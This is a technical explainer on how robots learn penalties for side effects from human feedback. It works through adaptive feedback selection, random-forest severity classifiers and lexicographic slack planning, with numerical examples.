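The score depends on the amount of smoothing. With (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the same mistake scores about 1.17 nats, so anyone who implements the method should fix the smoothing in advance and use the same amount for every cluster.

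A cluster's score is the average divergence over the states in it that the program queried in the previous round. Suppose three clusters score 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, and the batch must contain ten states. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, or 7.5, 1.9 and 0.6 states. The program rounds these down to 7, 1 and 0, then raises the 0 to 1 because every cluster must supply at least one state. It gives the one remaining place to the top-scoring cluster, so the batch has 8, 1 and 1 states. In the first round there is no feedback yet, so all clusters have equal weight.

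The score compares the new record with the prediction made before the latest answers came in. Comparing it with the retrained classifier's prediction would measure how well the classifier had learned those answers, and would hide its earlier errors. In the example, the retrained classifier predicts (2, 0, 1, 0), with frequencies (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the divergence from the record is 0.75 · ln(1.5), or about 0.30 nats.

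The remaining 0.30 may not reflect an error. The classifier predicted "mild" for the third action because the person had given that label in an earlier query about a similar state. Nobody gave the zero recorded for that action, because the program had asked only about the first action. If the third action is mildly harmful, the program is penalising a correct prediction for disagreeing with a default. The 2024 algorithm starts with every action marked harmless, and the example seems to follow it. The 2026 algorithm starts with labels drawn at random, with each level equally likely, so about two thirds of the unasked actions begin as harmful. With either algorithm, it would be safer to compare only the labels that people have given.

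### Frequencies hide which action is harmful

The frequencies record how many actions have each label but not which ones. Suppose the record for a state is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the classifier predicts (0, 0, 0, 2). The person has marked left as severe, but the classifier labels left harmless and back severe. Both lists have frequencies of (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is 0 and AFS treats the prediction as perfect. The planner would then avoid a safe move and might choose the one that breaks the bowl.

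This causes little trouble in the box problem, where every direction is equally bad, but it matters for the arm and the car, where the harm depends on the action.

In 2024, Anand and Saisubramanian compared the labels action by action instead:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a|s) · ln( p(a|s) / q(a|s) )

where the sum runs over the actions a in state s. This version notices the swap. As an illustration, one can use the workshop paper's penalties of 1 for none and 10 for severe, and divide by their sum to get probabilities. The record becomes (10, 1, 1, 1)/13 and the prediction (1, 1, 1, 10)/13, and the divergence is about 1.59 nats. But dividing by the sum creates a different gap. A state where all four actions are severe and one where all four are harmless both become (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so the program could not tell them apart.

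A simple alternative that avoids both problems is to score each labelled action by the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the person's label. If the person marks "left" severe and the classifier had given that a probability of 0.05, the score is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. (This is the KL divergence when the person's label has probability 1.) The average of these scores over the labelled actions depends on which action received which label, and it excludes unlabelled actions.

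### Choosing the format

To pick a format, AFS computes the following score for each one and takes the highest:

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( ln t / (n_f + ε) )

Here t is the current round number, n_f is the number of times the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V_f is the average divergence between the record and the new prediction over the critical states, measured the last time the person answered in that format. If the person does not answer, V_f does not change.

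Anand and colleagues call V_f the information gain and write that AFS picks the format that maximises it. But V_f is in the denominator of the formula, so a format scores higher when V_f is low. Anand and Saisubramanian explain this more clearly in the workshop paper, where they define the gain as the inverse of the divergence and state that a lower V_f means the feedback helps the robot learn. AFS sends more questions to clusters where the divergence is high, because the classifier was wrong there, but it prefers formats that leave the divergence low after retraining.

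The second term of the score favours formats that the program has rarely used. Suppose it is round 5 and the program has received approval once and corrections three times. For approval, let ψ = 0.9, C = 1 and V = 0.6, and for corrections let ψ = 0.8, C = 2 and V = 0.2. The first term is 1.5 for approval and 2.0 for corrections, so it favours corrections. The second term adds 1.27 to approval and 0.73 to corrections, so approval has the higher total, 2.77 against 2.73.

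Choosing feedback formats during learning makes sense because the best order is hard to predict. When Anand and Saisubramanian tested pairs of formats in simulation, demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after corrections in a task with breakable vases. In the 2021 survey of attitudes to side effects, respondents were also generally willing to give feedback in more than one format.

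A low V_f shows that the classifier agrees with the record, but the record may be wrong. Plain corrections mark everything except the chosen action as severe. If the classifier can easily reproduce that pattern, corrections will score well even with false labels. Contradictions between formats would raise the divergence, but the score can't be used to identify which format was wrong. In the 2018 blind-spot work, Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this problem with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which uses agreement among repeated labels to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong, then infers the most likely true label. AFS assumes that people's answers are accurate and has no such step.

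The available formats also limit what AFS can learn. Participants in the arm study could answer only by approval, correction, ranking or demonstration, without annotations. Under the published rules, none of these formats can produce a "mild" label, although the study counted several kinds of collision as mild. Adding annotated approval would have let the robot learn which collisions were mild.

### When to stop asking

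After each round, the program subtracts the cost of the query from the budget. It stops when the budget runs out, or when the divergence between the record and the prediction over all states falls below a threshold δ. A lower δ requires more queries but gives a closer match, and Anand and colleagues suggest setting δ according to how much safety the application needs. In simulation, stopping at the threshold took fewer queries than spending a budget of 400 and gave comparable results.

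The threshold misses the same errors as the scores. A classifier can reach a divergence of 0 even if it mixes up the actions in every state or reproduces false "severe" labels. Before stopping, a team could test the classifier on annotated answers held back from training, including a good number of harmful actions, and check how many it gets right action by action.

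## Extending the labels to states nobody labelled

However a team collects its labels, most state-action pairs will not have one. The pothole problem has 3,000 pairs, so 300 answers about single actions cover a tenth of them. The planner needs a penalty for every pair, so a model has to predict the severity of the other 2,700 from their features.

Each label becomes one row in a training table, together with the features. The features leave out the robot's coordinates, so a label on one rug cell in the box problem covers all the others. For the driving problem, Saisubramanian and colleagues used the car's speed, whether a puddle is present and whether a pedestrian is present. Speed is part of the state in that problem, so the rows do not need to include the action. Rows for the robot-arm state with labels (2, 0, 1, 0) must include it, because otherwise four rows with identical features would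 have three different labels.

### Random forests

The published versions of the method all use a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features, such as "pushing the box?" followed by "on rug?" The learning program picks the test that best separates the labels at each step, and it stops dividing a group when all its labels match or it is too small to split. These final groups are called leaves. To predict the severity of a new pair, the program applies the tests to the pair's features and uses the labels in the leaf the pair reaches.

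A single tree can change a lot if a few rows change. A forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the rows, with only a random subset of the features available at each test. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, the Python library that Saisubramanian and colleagues used, this randomness usually makes the forest slightly more biased than a single tree, but averaging reduces the variance by more than enough to make up for it.

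In the original design, each tree in the forest votes for one class, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities. Suppose two trees give a push a 55% chance of being harmless and a 45% chance of being severe, and a third tree gives 10% and 90%. With voting, the forest predicts "harmless" by two votes to one. Averaging gives 40% harmless and 60% severe, so the forest predicts "severe".

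### Regression on the penalty, or classification and a lookup

Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) convert each label to a penalty, then train a regression forest on the penalties. Each leaf predicts the average penalty of its training rows, and the forest averages these predictions across its trees. A prediction can therefore be 4 or 7.5, even though the training penalties are only 0, 5 and 10.

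In the later papers, Anand and Saisubramanian use a classification forest, which predicts "none", "mild" or "severe". They then look up the penalty for that level. The penalties were 1, 5 and 10 in the 2024 workshop paper and 0, 5 and 10 in 2026. (A later section deals with how to choose these numbers.)

Both designs need settings for the forest, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth. The programs try randomly chosen settings and score each by three-fold cross-validation. They divide the labelled rows into three parts, train on two, measure the error on the third, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They then keep the settings with the lowest mean squared error.

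Squared error is an unusual choice for a classifier, and it requires numbers for the levels. Anand and Saisubramanian code them as 0, 1 and 2 in the 2026 version. Predicting "none" for a severe pair then gives an error of 2² = 4, and predicting "mild" gives 1. The regression uses 0, 5 and 10, so the errors are 100 and 25, in the same ratio. Squared error takes the order of the levels into account, but it penalizes a false alarm as much as a miss of the same size. In the classifier it affects only the choice of settings, because the forest still predicts the level with the highest probability.

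The difference between the designs shows when similar pairs have different labels. Suppose ten pairs have identical features, and people have labelled five of them none, two mild and three severe. They all end up in the same leaf. Classification picks the most common label, "none", so all ten pairs get a penalty of 0. Regression gives

(5 × 0 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 10) / 10 = 4

If the robot carries out all ten actions, the true penalty is 40. The regression predicts 40 and the classifier predicts 0, although half of the actions do damage. The classifier can also overestimate the penalty. With six severe labels and four harmless ones, it predicts 100 when the true penalty is 60.

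If people answer perfectly and the features determine the severity, such a mixture never occurs and the two designs give the same penalties. It occurs when two labellers disagree, when a feature is missing, or when a feedback format fills in wrong labels, as plain corrections do.

Classification has some practical advantages. People can check a predicted level more easily than a predicted number, and AFS needs levels because it compares their frequencies. A team can also change the penalty for "severe" without retraining the model.

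### Expected penalties

A team can keep these advantages without losing the minority labels. The classifier already computes a probability for each level, so the program can use these probabilities to calculate an expected penalty instead of looking up the penalty for the most likely level:

R̂_N(s, a) = Σ P(l | s, a) · k(l)

Here l runs over the three levels, P(l | s, a) is the forest's probability for level l, and k(l) is the penalty for that level. For the ten pairs this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, the same penalty as the regression. But if the owner later raises the penalty for severe damage to 50, the program can recalculate the result as 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 16 without retraining.

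This seems safer than the lookup because the planner only needs a number to weigh against the length of a detour, and choosing a single level first discards information that bears on that number. With the lookup, a plan with a 49% chance of breaking a glass bowl can receive no penalty.

However, errors in the labels carry over to the expected penalty. Suppose one of four actions in a state is severe and the classifier's features do not include the action. If a plain correction marks one action "none" and three "severe", the expected penalty is 7.5 for every action, when the true average is 2.5. This error is cautious, but it could still make the robot take long, needless detours. Missed severe labels would make the penalty too low.

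### Using the order of the levels

An ordinary classification tree ignores the order of the three levels, so it treats confusing severe with none as no worse than confusing severe with mild. Regression respects the order but also assumes distances between the levels, since penalties of 0, 5 and 10 make severe damage exactly twice as bad as mild. Ordinal regression is for categories with a natural order. *Ordinal regression methods* (Gutiérrez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2016) surveys the field.

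One common form learns a hidden score for each case and two cut-offs. A case below the lower cut-off is "none", one between the two is "mild", and one above the upper cut-off is "severe". Because this form learns the cut-offs from the data, nobody has to specify how far apart the levels are. Another form trains two yes-or-no models, one for "worse than none" and one for "worse than mild". For the ten pairs, these would give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. With penalties of 0, 5 and 10, the expected penalty is again 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.

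The ordinal approach would mostly change how the model learns from few labels. A mild case would help the first yes-or-no model recognise harm in general, whereas a plain classifier treats mild and severe cases as unrelated. The ordinal approach would also make the choice of settings less arbitrary. Serrat and Ruiz argue that the numbers attached to ordered classes are often arbitrary, so an error measure based on their differences may not be the best choice, and this objection applies to squared error on the codes 0, 1 and 2. But ordinal regression would not help with the ten pairs if the program still picked the single most likely level, because that level would still be "none".

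### Heavier weights for severe cases

Another option is to give severe examples more weight in training. The forests in scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble* accept a weight for each training row. If each severe row among the ten pairs has a weight of 2, the "severe" labels add up to 6, against 5 for "none" and 2 for "mild", and the classifier predicts "severe".

With only two levels, none and severe, and a weight of w on severe rows, a leaf predicts "severe" when more than 1/(1 + w) of its rows are severe. That threshold is half at a weight of 1 and a fifth at a weight of 4. This suggests setting the weight to the penalty for missing a severe case divided by the penalty for a false alarm. If the penalty is 10 for a broken vase and 2 for an unnecessary detour, the weight is 5, and the forest flags any group in which more than a sixth of the pairs are severe.

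An expected penalty calculated from weighted rows counts severity twice, because those rows no longer reflect how often severe damage occurs. With a weight of 2, the expected penalty for the ten pairs is 70/13, or about 5.4, instead of 4. A team that wants the planner to weigh harm against task cost should probably leave the rows unweighted and put the severity into k(l).

### Why prediction is easy in the published tests

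In most of the simulations the forest has very little to learn. The box problem's grid has 225 cells, but without the coordinates there are only six combinations of features, two for pushing and three for the surface. The driving problem has eight. In a preprint of the AFS paper, Anand and Saisubramanian list the combinations that can occur in two of their test problems:

| Problem | Combination | Severity |
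|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Concrete, no puddle | None |
| Navigation | Grass, no puddle | Mild |
| Navigation | Grass, puddle | Severe |
| Vase | No vase, no carpet | None |
| Vase | Vase, carpet | Mild |
| Vase | Vase, no carpet | Severe |

For each problem the forest only has to reproduce three rows, and one correct label per row would be enough. If the rarest combination makes up a tenth of the pairs, 30 random questions will miss it about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). With two features the forest has little to randomise, so a single tree would do about as well.

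Leaving out the coordinates makes it possible to extend the labels to states nobody labelled. With them, a tree might have learned that everything to the right of column 7 is severe, just because the first few harmful labels came from there. Without them it avoids that mistake, but it also cannot learn that one rug is an antique and another is a doormat unless some other feature distinguishes them.

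The researchers chose the features knowing what causes the damage. The same is true of the arm study, where the state recorded which object the arm was holding, whether there was an obstacle and whether the obstacle was fragile, which are the facts that determine severity under the study's rules. In a real kitchen, the system would have to recognise from camera images that a bowl is glass, and errors there would add to the errors in the labels. The good results in these tests are therefore evidence that the method works when the right features are available, but they don't show much about how well a forest would perform with dozens of features when only three matter.

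### Results for each severity level

Overall accuracy can hide a failure on the harmful pairs, so Anand and Saisubramanian's workshop paper also reports an F1 score for each level. For "severe", precision is the share of the pairs predicted severe that really are severe, and recall is the share of the truly severe pairs that the model predicts as severe. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

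Suppose 10 pairs are severe, and the model marks 8 pairs as severe, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.

The table shows the workshop paper's average scores over three test instances of each problem. In both problems the robot could avoid all side effects. In this version of the box problem, the robot can wrap the box, and pushing an unwrapped box causes mild damage on wood and severe damage on carpet.

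| Source of the labels | Vase: mild | Vase: severe | Vase: accuracy | Box: mild | Box: severe | Box: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 92.3% |
| AFS | 0.85 | 0.82 | 95.7% | 0.87 | 0.00 | 83.7% |
| Plain corrections | 0.00 | 0.60 | 83.0% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 70.5% |
| Annotated approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 73.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |
| Plain approval | 0.00 | 0.40 | 73.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |
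| Demonstration mismatch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61.6% |

Plain corrections do better in the vase problem than their score of 0.60 suggests. Their F1 score on harmless pairs was 1.00, so the classifier never confused a harmful pair with a harmless one. Plain corrections cannot produce a "mild" label, so the classifier marked the mild pairs as severe, which lowered its precision on "severe". If every side effect is avoidable, this mislabelling should do no harm, since the robot has reason to avoid both mild and severe side effects.

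AFS had the opposite problem in the box task, scoring 0.87 on mild and 0 on severe. Its plans still caused no side effects in the paper's simulations of that task. The reason may be that the classifier predicted "mild" for many of the severe pairs. Wrapping the box takes only one step, so a penalty of 5 is already enough to make it worthwhile. Confusing severe with mild matters much more when the robot has to choose between them. In a version of the vase problem where damage was unavoidable, AFS scored 0.72 on severe and annotated corrections scored 0.86.

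The perfect scores for annotated corrections are puzzling. In a state with four actions, correcting a mild action should give one "none", one "mild" and two filled-in "severe" labels. The vase classifier uses only the vase and the carpet as features, so all four labels would fall in the same leaf, which would predict "severe", the most common label. Since the classifier got every mild pair right, the program probably left out the filled-in labels or gave them the annotated level.

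### Why annotated approval scored no better than plain approval

Annotated approval is the only approval format that can teach the classifier about mild damage, but it scored 0.00 on the mild label, the same as plain approval. Anand and Saisubramanian do not explain why the annotations make no difference.

In the box results, the two approval-format classifiers and the demonstration-mismatch classifier each had an accuracy of 61.57% and an F1 score of 0.76 on harmless pairs. All three seem to have predicted "none" for every pair. A classifier that does this has an accuracy equal to the share of harmless pairs, and if that share is 61.57%, its F1 score on harmless pairs is 2 × 0.6157 / 1.6157, or 0.76.

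The likely cause is that the classifier trains on the workshop algorithm's default label of "safe" along with the person's answers. Suppose 200 pairs share the features "vase, carpet", and a person has marked 40 of them as mild. The other 160 keep the default label, so the leaf contains 160 "none" and 40 "mild", and the classifier predicts "none". Under plain approval, those 40 would be labelled "severe" instead, and the prediction would be the same. The extra question about severity cannot change the prediction until the answers outnumber the defaults.

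This explanation is a guess about the program, but it fits other results. Corrections label all the actions in a state at once, so they replace defaults faster than approval does, and they scored better. In the 2026 paper's worked example, a person labels one action mild, but the classifier trained on that label still predicts that all four actions are harmless. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute such errors to a lack of data in early rounds.

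### When severe cases are rare

Anand and Saisubramanian also tested the workshop method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. They counted a collision as a severe side effect and used no mild level. Their data contained about 300,000 harmless states and about 4,000 severe ones.

| Source of the labels | F1, none | F1, severe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.99 | 0.00 | 98.68% |
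| Demonstration mismatch | 0.87 | 0.03 | 77.69% |
| AFS | 0.84 | 0.03 | 71.98% |

The gaze classifier has by far the highest accuracy but is useless, because it probably never flagged a collision. Its accuracy of 98.68% and its F1 score of 0.99 on harmless states are exactly what a model would get by predicting "none" for all 304,000 states, of which 300,000 are harmless.

The other two are hardly better at finding the severe states. A program that flagged 28% of the states at random would have about the same accuracy as AFS, and its F1 score on severe would be about 0.025. Anand and Saisubramanian blame the imbalance in the data. The features probably contributed too, since the classifier worked from the coordinates of the chicken and the cars, which can combine in many ways. Freeway is the only test in this group where the forest really had to generalise.

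Choosing settings by squared error makes the imbalance worse. With the codes 0 and 2, a model that always predicts "none" has a mean squared error of 4 × 4,000 / 304,000, or about 0.05. A model that catches every collision but also flags 5% of the harmless states has an error of about 0.20. Cross-validation would select the first model, although most people would rather have the second.

Weighting severe rows more heavily could help. To give the two classes equal influence, each severe row needs a weight of 75, and the forest would then flag any leaf with more than about 1.3% severe states. That would probably flag too many states in a game where cars are always near. A smaller weight based on how bad a collision is seems more sensible. A team could also choose the settings by the F1 score or the recall on severe states instead of squared error. None of these changes helps if the features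 do not separate collisions from near misses.

### When there are no labels

A forest makes a prediction even for a pair whose combination of features nobody has labelled. Each tree sends the pair to some leaf, and the prediction comes from the labelled pairs there. In the box problem, for example, the harmless surface has the highest code, 3. If the program treats the codes as ordinary numbers, a tree might test whether the surface type is greater than 2.5. A new carpet with code 4 would then get the same prediction as type 3, and the robot would push the box across it without any penalty.

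The "safe" default, which the preprint also uses, adds to this optimism. It matches the robot's original model, which contains no side effects, and lets the robot work from the first day. But it treats a state with no label as if someone had labelled it safe. The number of errors also understates their effect, because a planner looks for efficient routes. It will take a detour around a place wrongly marked as severe, but it will be drawn to one wrongly marked as harmless.

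The random starting labels of the 2026 algorithm may work better, although they seem worse. In the group of 200 vase pairs, about 53 of the 160 unanswered pairs would start at each level. The person's 40 "mild" labels raise that level's total to 93, so the classifier predicts "mild". Because random defaults are spread about evenly across the levels, a modest number of consistent answers can decide the prediction. With few answers, though, the prediction depends on chance.

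A simpler solution is to train only on pairs that a person has labelled, and to handle the rest openly. When there are only a few combinations of features, a team does not need a forest. It can make a table with one row per combination and calculate each penalty as

(sum of the penalties in the row's labels + m × p₀) / (n + m)

where n is the number of labels in the row, p₀ is a starting penalty and m is the number of labels that the starting penalty is worth. With p₀ = 5 and m = 2, a combination with no labels gets a penalty of 5, so the robot avoids it if the detour is short. After eight harmless labels the penalty falls to 1, and after three severe ones it rises to 8.

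The empty rows in the table are also the combinations to ask about next. If there are too many features for a table, the program can still count the labelled pairs that share a leaf with the new pair, or that match it on the important features. If the count is below some minimum, such as five, the robot could stop and ask instead of relying on the prediction.

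## Replanning with the learned penalty

Once the planner has a penalty for every state-action pair, it can solve the original problem again, this time weighing harm against task performance. Published work does this in two ways. Saisubramanian and colleagues use lexicographic planning, which minimises the penalty while capping the loss in task performance. Anand and Saisubramanian use weighted-sum planning, which adds the penalty to the task cost and minimises the total. The two methods can produce different routes from the same labels.

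### Lexicographic planning with slack

Let V₁(π) be the expected task cost of policy π from the start state, and V_N(π) its expected total penalty. V₁* is the lowest task cost that any policy achieves. The planner solves

minimise V_N(π) subject to V₁(π) ≤ V₁* + δ

where δ ≥ 0 is the slack, measured in the units of the task. If several policies have the same penalty, the planner takes the one with the lowest task cost.

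Suppose a robot can push a box to its goal along three routes, and each move takes one step. With the penalties from the 2022 experiments (0 for none, 5 for mild, 10 for severe), the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Steps | Harmful squares | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 severe | 20 |
| B | 12 | 3 mild | 15 |
| C | 18 | None | 0 |

With no slack, only route A qualifies. A slack of 3 allows up to 13 steps, so B also qualifies, and the planner chooses B because its penalty is lower. With a slack of 8, C qualifies too.

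A slack of 0 gives the task absolute priority, so the robot would dirty any number of rugs to save one step. With a positive slack, the robot will use every spare step if that prevents a single mild mark. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the optimal task value lowers the penalty by only three units. They concede that such a trade is often not worthwhile, but their method does nothing to prevent it.

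### Calculating the slack

An owner can set the slack directly, or the program can calculate the smallest slack that avoids every side effect. The 2022 algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the task alone and record its cost from the start state.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to 0.
3. Solve the task again with the actions that remain.
4. If no solution exists, return an infinite slack. Otherwise, return the absolute difference between the two costs.

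In the three-route example, the solutions to the two problems take 10 and 18 steps, so the slack is 8 and the planner selects C. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that no smaller slack would be enough if the program knows which actions cause side effects and solves both problems exactly. An owner who thinks eight extra steps are too many can set a lower slack.

In practice the program has only predicted penalties, and many will be slightly above 0. With the table formula in the previous section, for example, a combination with eight harmless labels still has a penalty of 1. If step 2 disabled every action with a penalty above 0, it would close the whole floor and report that harm is unavoidable. The program needs a cut-off, such as 2.5, halfway between "none" and "mild". Even then, one false "severe" prediction at a doorway that every safe route uses would make the slack infinite.

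If pushes can slip, a push beside a rug can slide onto it and leave the robot in a cell where the program has disabled every push. A policy that avoids all side effects must therefore stay far enough from the rug to rule out such a slip, and it needs more slack to cover the longer detour.

When side effects are unavoidable, the algorithm gives no usable slack value. Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack in those experiments to 15% of the expected task cost, because the slacks calculated for avoidable side effects were typically within 15%. This default can be too small to help. Without route C, for example, the robot would need 2 steps of slack to take route B, but 15% of ten steps is only 1.5, so it would keep making two severe marks.

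The program would get a finite slack in every case if it found the lowest penalty that any policy achieves, then the lowest task cost among the policies that achieve it, and subtracted V₁*. Without route C, the lowest penalty is 15 and the slack is 2. Before anyone chose a slack, the program could also show the owner all the options: no extra steps for a penalty of 20, two for 15, and eight for 0. The owner could then easily see which options add too many steps for the penalty they avoid.

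### How the type of label changes the route

The example so far assumes that people marked all three levels. Strict approval raises the mild penalties to 10, and lenient approval lowers them to 0. The planner then works with these totals:

| Route | Three levels | Strict approval | Lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 steps) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B (12 steps) | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| C (18 steps) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
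| **Choice at slack 3** | B | A | B |
| **Choice at slack 8** | C | C | B |

With a slack of 3, strict approval leads the planner to route A. Every harmful square has the same penalty, so the planner picks the route that crosses the fewest. Route A leaves two severe marks, while B would have left three mild ones and taken two more steps. With a slack of 8, the planner chooses C, so failing to distinguish mild from severe harm does no damage. The slack algorithm also gives the right answer under strict approval, because it only uses information about which actions cause some harm.

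Lenient approval fails at the larger slack. Routes B and C both appear harmless, so the planner takes the shorter one. The robot makes three mild marks even though the owner would have allowed the clean route, and raising the slack further changes nothing. The slack algorithm also fails, because it disables only the severe squares. It finds route B at 12 steps and wrongly reports that a slack of 2 is enough to avoid all side effects.

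### Adding the penalty to the task cost

In the AFS experiments, the planner optimises one combined reward:

R(s, a) = θ₁ R_T(s, a) + θ₂ R̂_N(s, a)

Here R_T is the task reward, R̂_N is the learned penalty, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fixed weights. Anand and Saisubramanian set both weights to 1. Equal weights do not mean equal importance, since one mild side effect counts as much as five moves. (The next section covers the choice of these numbers.)

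The three routes have totals of 30, 27 and 18, so the planner chooses C. It would make the same choice for an owner who could spare only three extra steps, because the weighted sum does not limit the length of a detour. If C took 26 steps, more than two and a half times as many as A, its total would still be the lowest.

Any ordinary planner can solve the weighted sum, and unavoidable harm needs no special treatment. The weighted sum also avoids the long detours around mild harm that slack allows. Suppose a ten-step route has one mild square and the clean route takes 18 steps. With a slack of 8, the lexicographic planner takes the clean route to prevent one mild mark. The weighted totals are 15 and 18, so the weighted planner makes the mark and saves eight steps.

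A weighted sum also cannot produce every sensible choice. With a weight of w on the penalty, the totals are 10 + 20w for A, 12 + 15w for B and 18 for C. Below w = 0.4 the planner chooses A, and above it the planner chooses C. At exactly 0.4 all three routes total 18, and B can be chosen only if the tie happens to break in its favor. If B took 13 steps, no weight would select it, although the lexicographic planner would still choose it at a slack of 3. An owner who tuned the weight would see the robot switch directly from two severe marks to an eight-step detour.

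Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, construct a small problem in which no weights single out the best lexicographic policy. The construction relies on two groups of states with opposite priorities. The side-effect method has the same priorities in every state, so the route example resembles it more closely.

Speed is not a strong reason to prefer the weighted sum. Wray and colleagues timed it against their lexicographic algorithm on road maps of ten American cities, with travel time and driver fatigue as the objectives. On an ordinary processor, the lexicographic algorithm took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long.

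A planner could also combine the two ideas by minimising the weighted sum among policies within the slack. With a slack of 3 it would choose route B, with a sum of 27 against 30. The slack would protect the task and the weight would stop the robot from using spare steps on trivial improvements, but the owner would have to set two numbers instead of one.

### A slack limit at every state

The slack in these examples limits the cost of the whole trip. The formula that Saisubramanian and colleagues print for lexicographic planning, which comes from Wray and colleagues, works differently. It removes actions state by state. Let Q₁(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the best task policy. In terms of costs, the planner keeps the actions

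A₂(s) = { a : Q₁(s, a) − min Q₁(s, a′) ≤ η }, with η = (1 − γ) δ

where the minimum runs over all actions a′ in that state. It then minimises the penalty using only these actions.

The factor (1 − γ) comes from a worst-case argument. If the robot gives up as much as η at its first step, it can give up η again at the next one, which counts as γη from the start, and so on. The total loss is at most

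η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ

Wray and colleagues' proof covers a robot that uses its full allowance at every step forever, but a robot that makes one detour around a rug uses the allowance only once.

This matters a great deal with γ = 0.95, the value used in the 2022 experiments. A route of n steps has a discounted cost of (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05, so A costs 8.03, B costs 9.19 and C costs 12.06. The slack is 12.06 − 8.03 = 4.03, and the allowed gap at each state is 0.05 × 4.03, or about 0.20. If the three routes split at the start, the first move along C is 4.03 worse than the first move along A, which is twenty times the allowed gap. The first move along B is 1.17 worse. The rule removes both moves, so the robot takes route A and makes two severe marks, even though the program calculated the slack so that C would qualify.

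Splitting the detour into small deviations does not help. On an open grid, a move away from the goal adds two steps. Made d steps from the goal, it reduces the return by 1.95 × 0.95ᵈ, which falls below the slack of 0.20 only when d is at least 45. The longest direct trip across an empty 15-by-15 grid is 28 moves, so with this slack the robot could choose only between equally short routes.

The rule is just as restrictive for the simulated car, which avoids splashing people by slowing down. A slow move costs 2 instead of 1, so the car needs an allowed gap of at least 1. That requires a slack of at least 20, which equals the discounted cost of driving fast forever.

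The 2022 results do not fit such a strict rule. The calculated slacks were typically within 15% of the task cost. A task whose moves cost 1 has a discounted cost of at most 20, so the slack would be at most 3 and the gap at most 0.15. Raising the slack towards the calculated value should have made almost no difference, yet Saisubramanian and colleagues found that penalties tended to fall as they raised it. Their paper describes the solver only as "a lexicographic variant of LAO*", a search algorithm that finds an optimal policy without examining every state. The solver probably applied the slack more loosely than the printed formula. Wray and colleagues note that the bound can be relaxed in practice.

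Relaxing it can let the robot take too many extra steps over a whole trip. If η equals the full slack of 4.03, route C qualifies, but the robot can use the same slack again at the next fork. In a building with five such rooms in a row, it could take 40 extra steps on a 50-step trip. Anyone who reimplements the method should calculate the finished policy's task cost from the start state and compare it with V₁* + δ.

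### A slack limit on the whole trip

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, define slack as a limit on the expected cost from the start state, which is how the route example treats it. They point out that state-by-state limits remove too many actions and so cannot guarantee the best policy. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein had shown in 2015 that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The same 2015 paper offered an exact method, which solves a series of constrained problems. For a task and one penalty, it has two stages:

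1. Find the lowest expected task cost, V₁*.
2. Minimise the expected penalty subject to an expected task cost of at most V₁* + δ.

To break ties as Saisubramanian and colleagues do, the program can add a third stage that minimises task cost without raising the penalty.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear limits, can solve each stage. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s during a trip. Stage 2 is then

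minimise Σ x(s, a) · R_N(s, a) subject to Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a) ≤ V₁* + δ

where C(s, a) is the task cost of the action and both sums run over all state-action pairs. Further constraints make the robot leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the goal. The policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state.

The optimal policy may choose actions at random. With a slack of 3, the robot could take route C with probability 3/8 and route A otherwise. The average length would be 13 steps and the average penalty 12.5, compared with a penalty of 15 for always taking route B. Miura and colleagues show that random policies can do better than any fixed policy in this kind of problem, so methods that look only for fixed policies can miss the optimum.

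Owners may not want this. The slack now limits the average trip, so someone who allowed three extra steps would sometimes wait for eight. The five trips along A would each leave two severe marks, the kind the owner most wanted to avoid. A fixed policy is also easier to explain and check. But finding the best fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. When there are only a few sensible routes, a program can compare them all, as in the example.

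Miura and colleagues compared the exact method with the state-by-state one on a simulated rescue, in which a vehicle searches for a survivor and must save time first and fuel second. As they increased the slack, the exact method traded time for fuel gradually, while the state-by-state method made sudden jumps. Their plain linear program failed on the larger rescue problems, which had tens of millions of states. A search that generated states only as needed solved most of them after generating a few thousand states. The published side-effect problems are far smaller. The box problem has about 450 states, so a plain linear program should be enough.

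The problems in that paper have no discount factor, so a broken bowl adds the same penalty wherever it is on the route. The 2022 side-effect model discounts the penalty as well as the task cost, which introduces a further distortion. At γ = 0.95, a severe side effect 14 steps away has a penalty of 10 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 4.9, which is less than the penalty for a mild one now. A planner might therefore put off harm until late in the trip, even if the harm is worse then.

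### Slack compared with hard constraints

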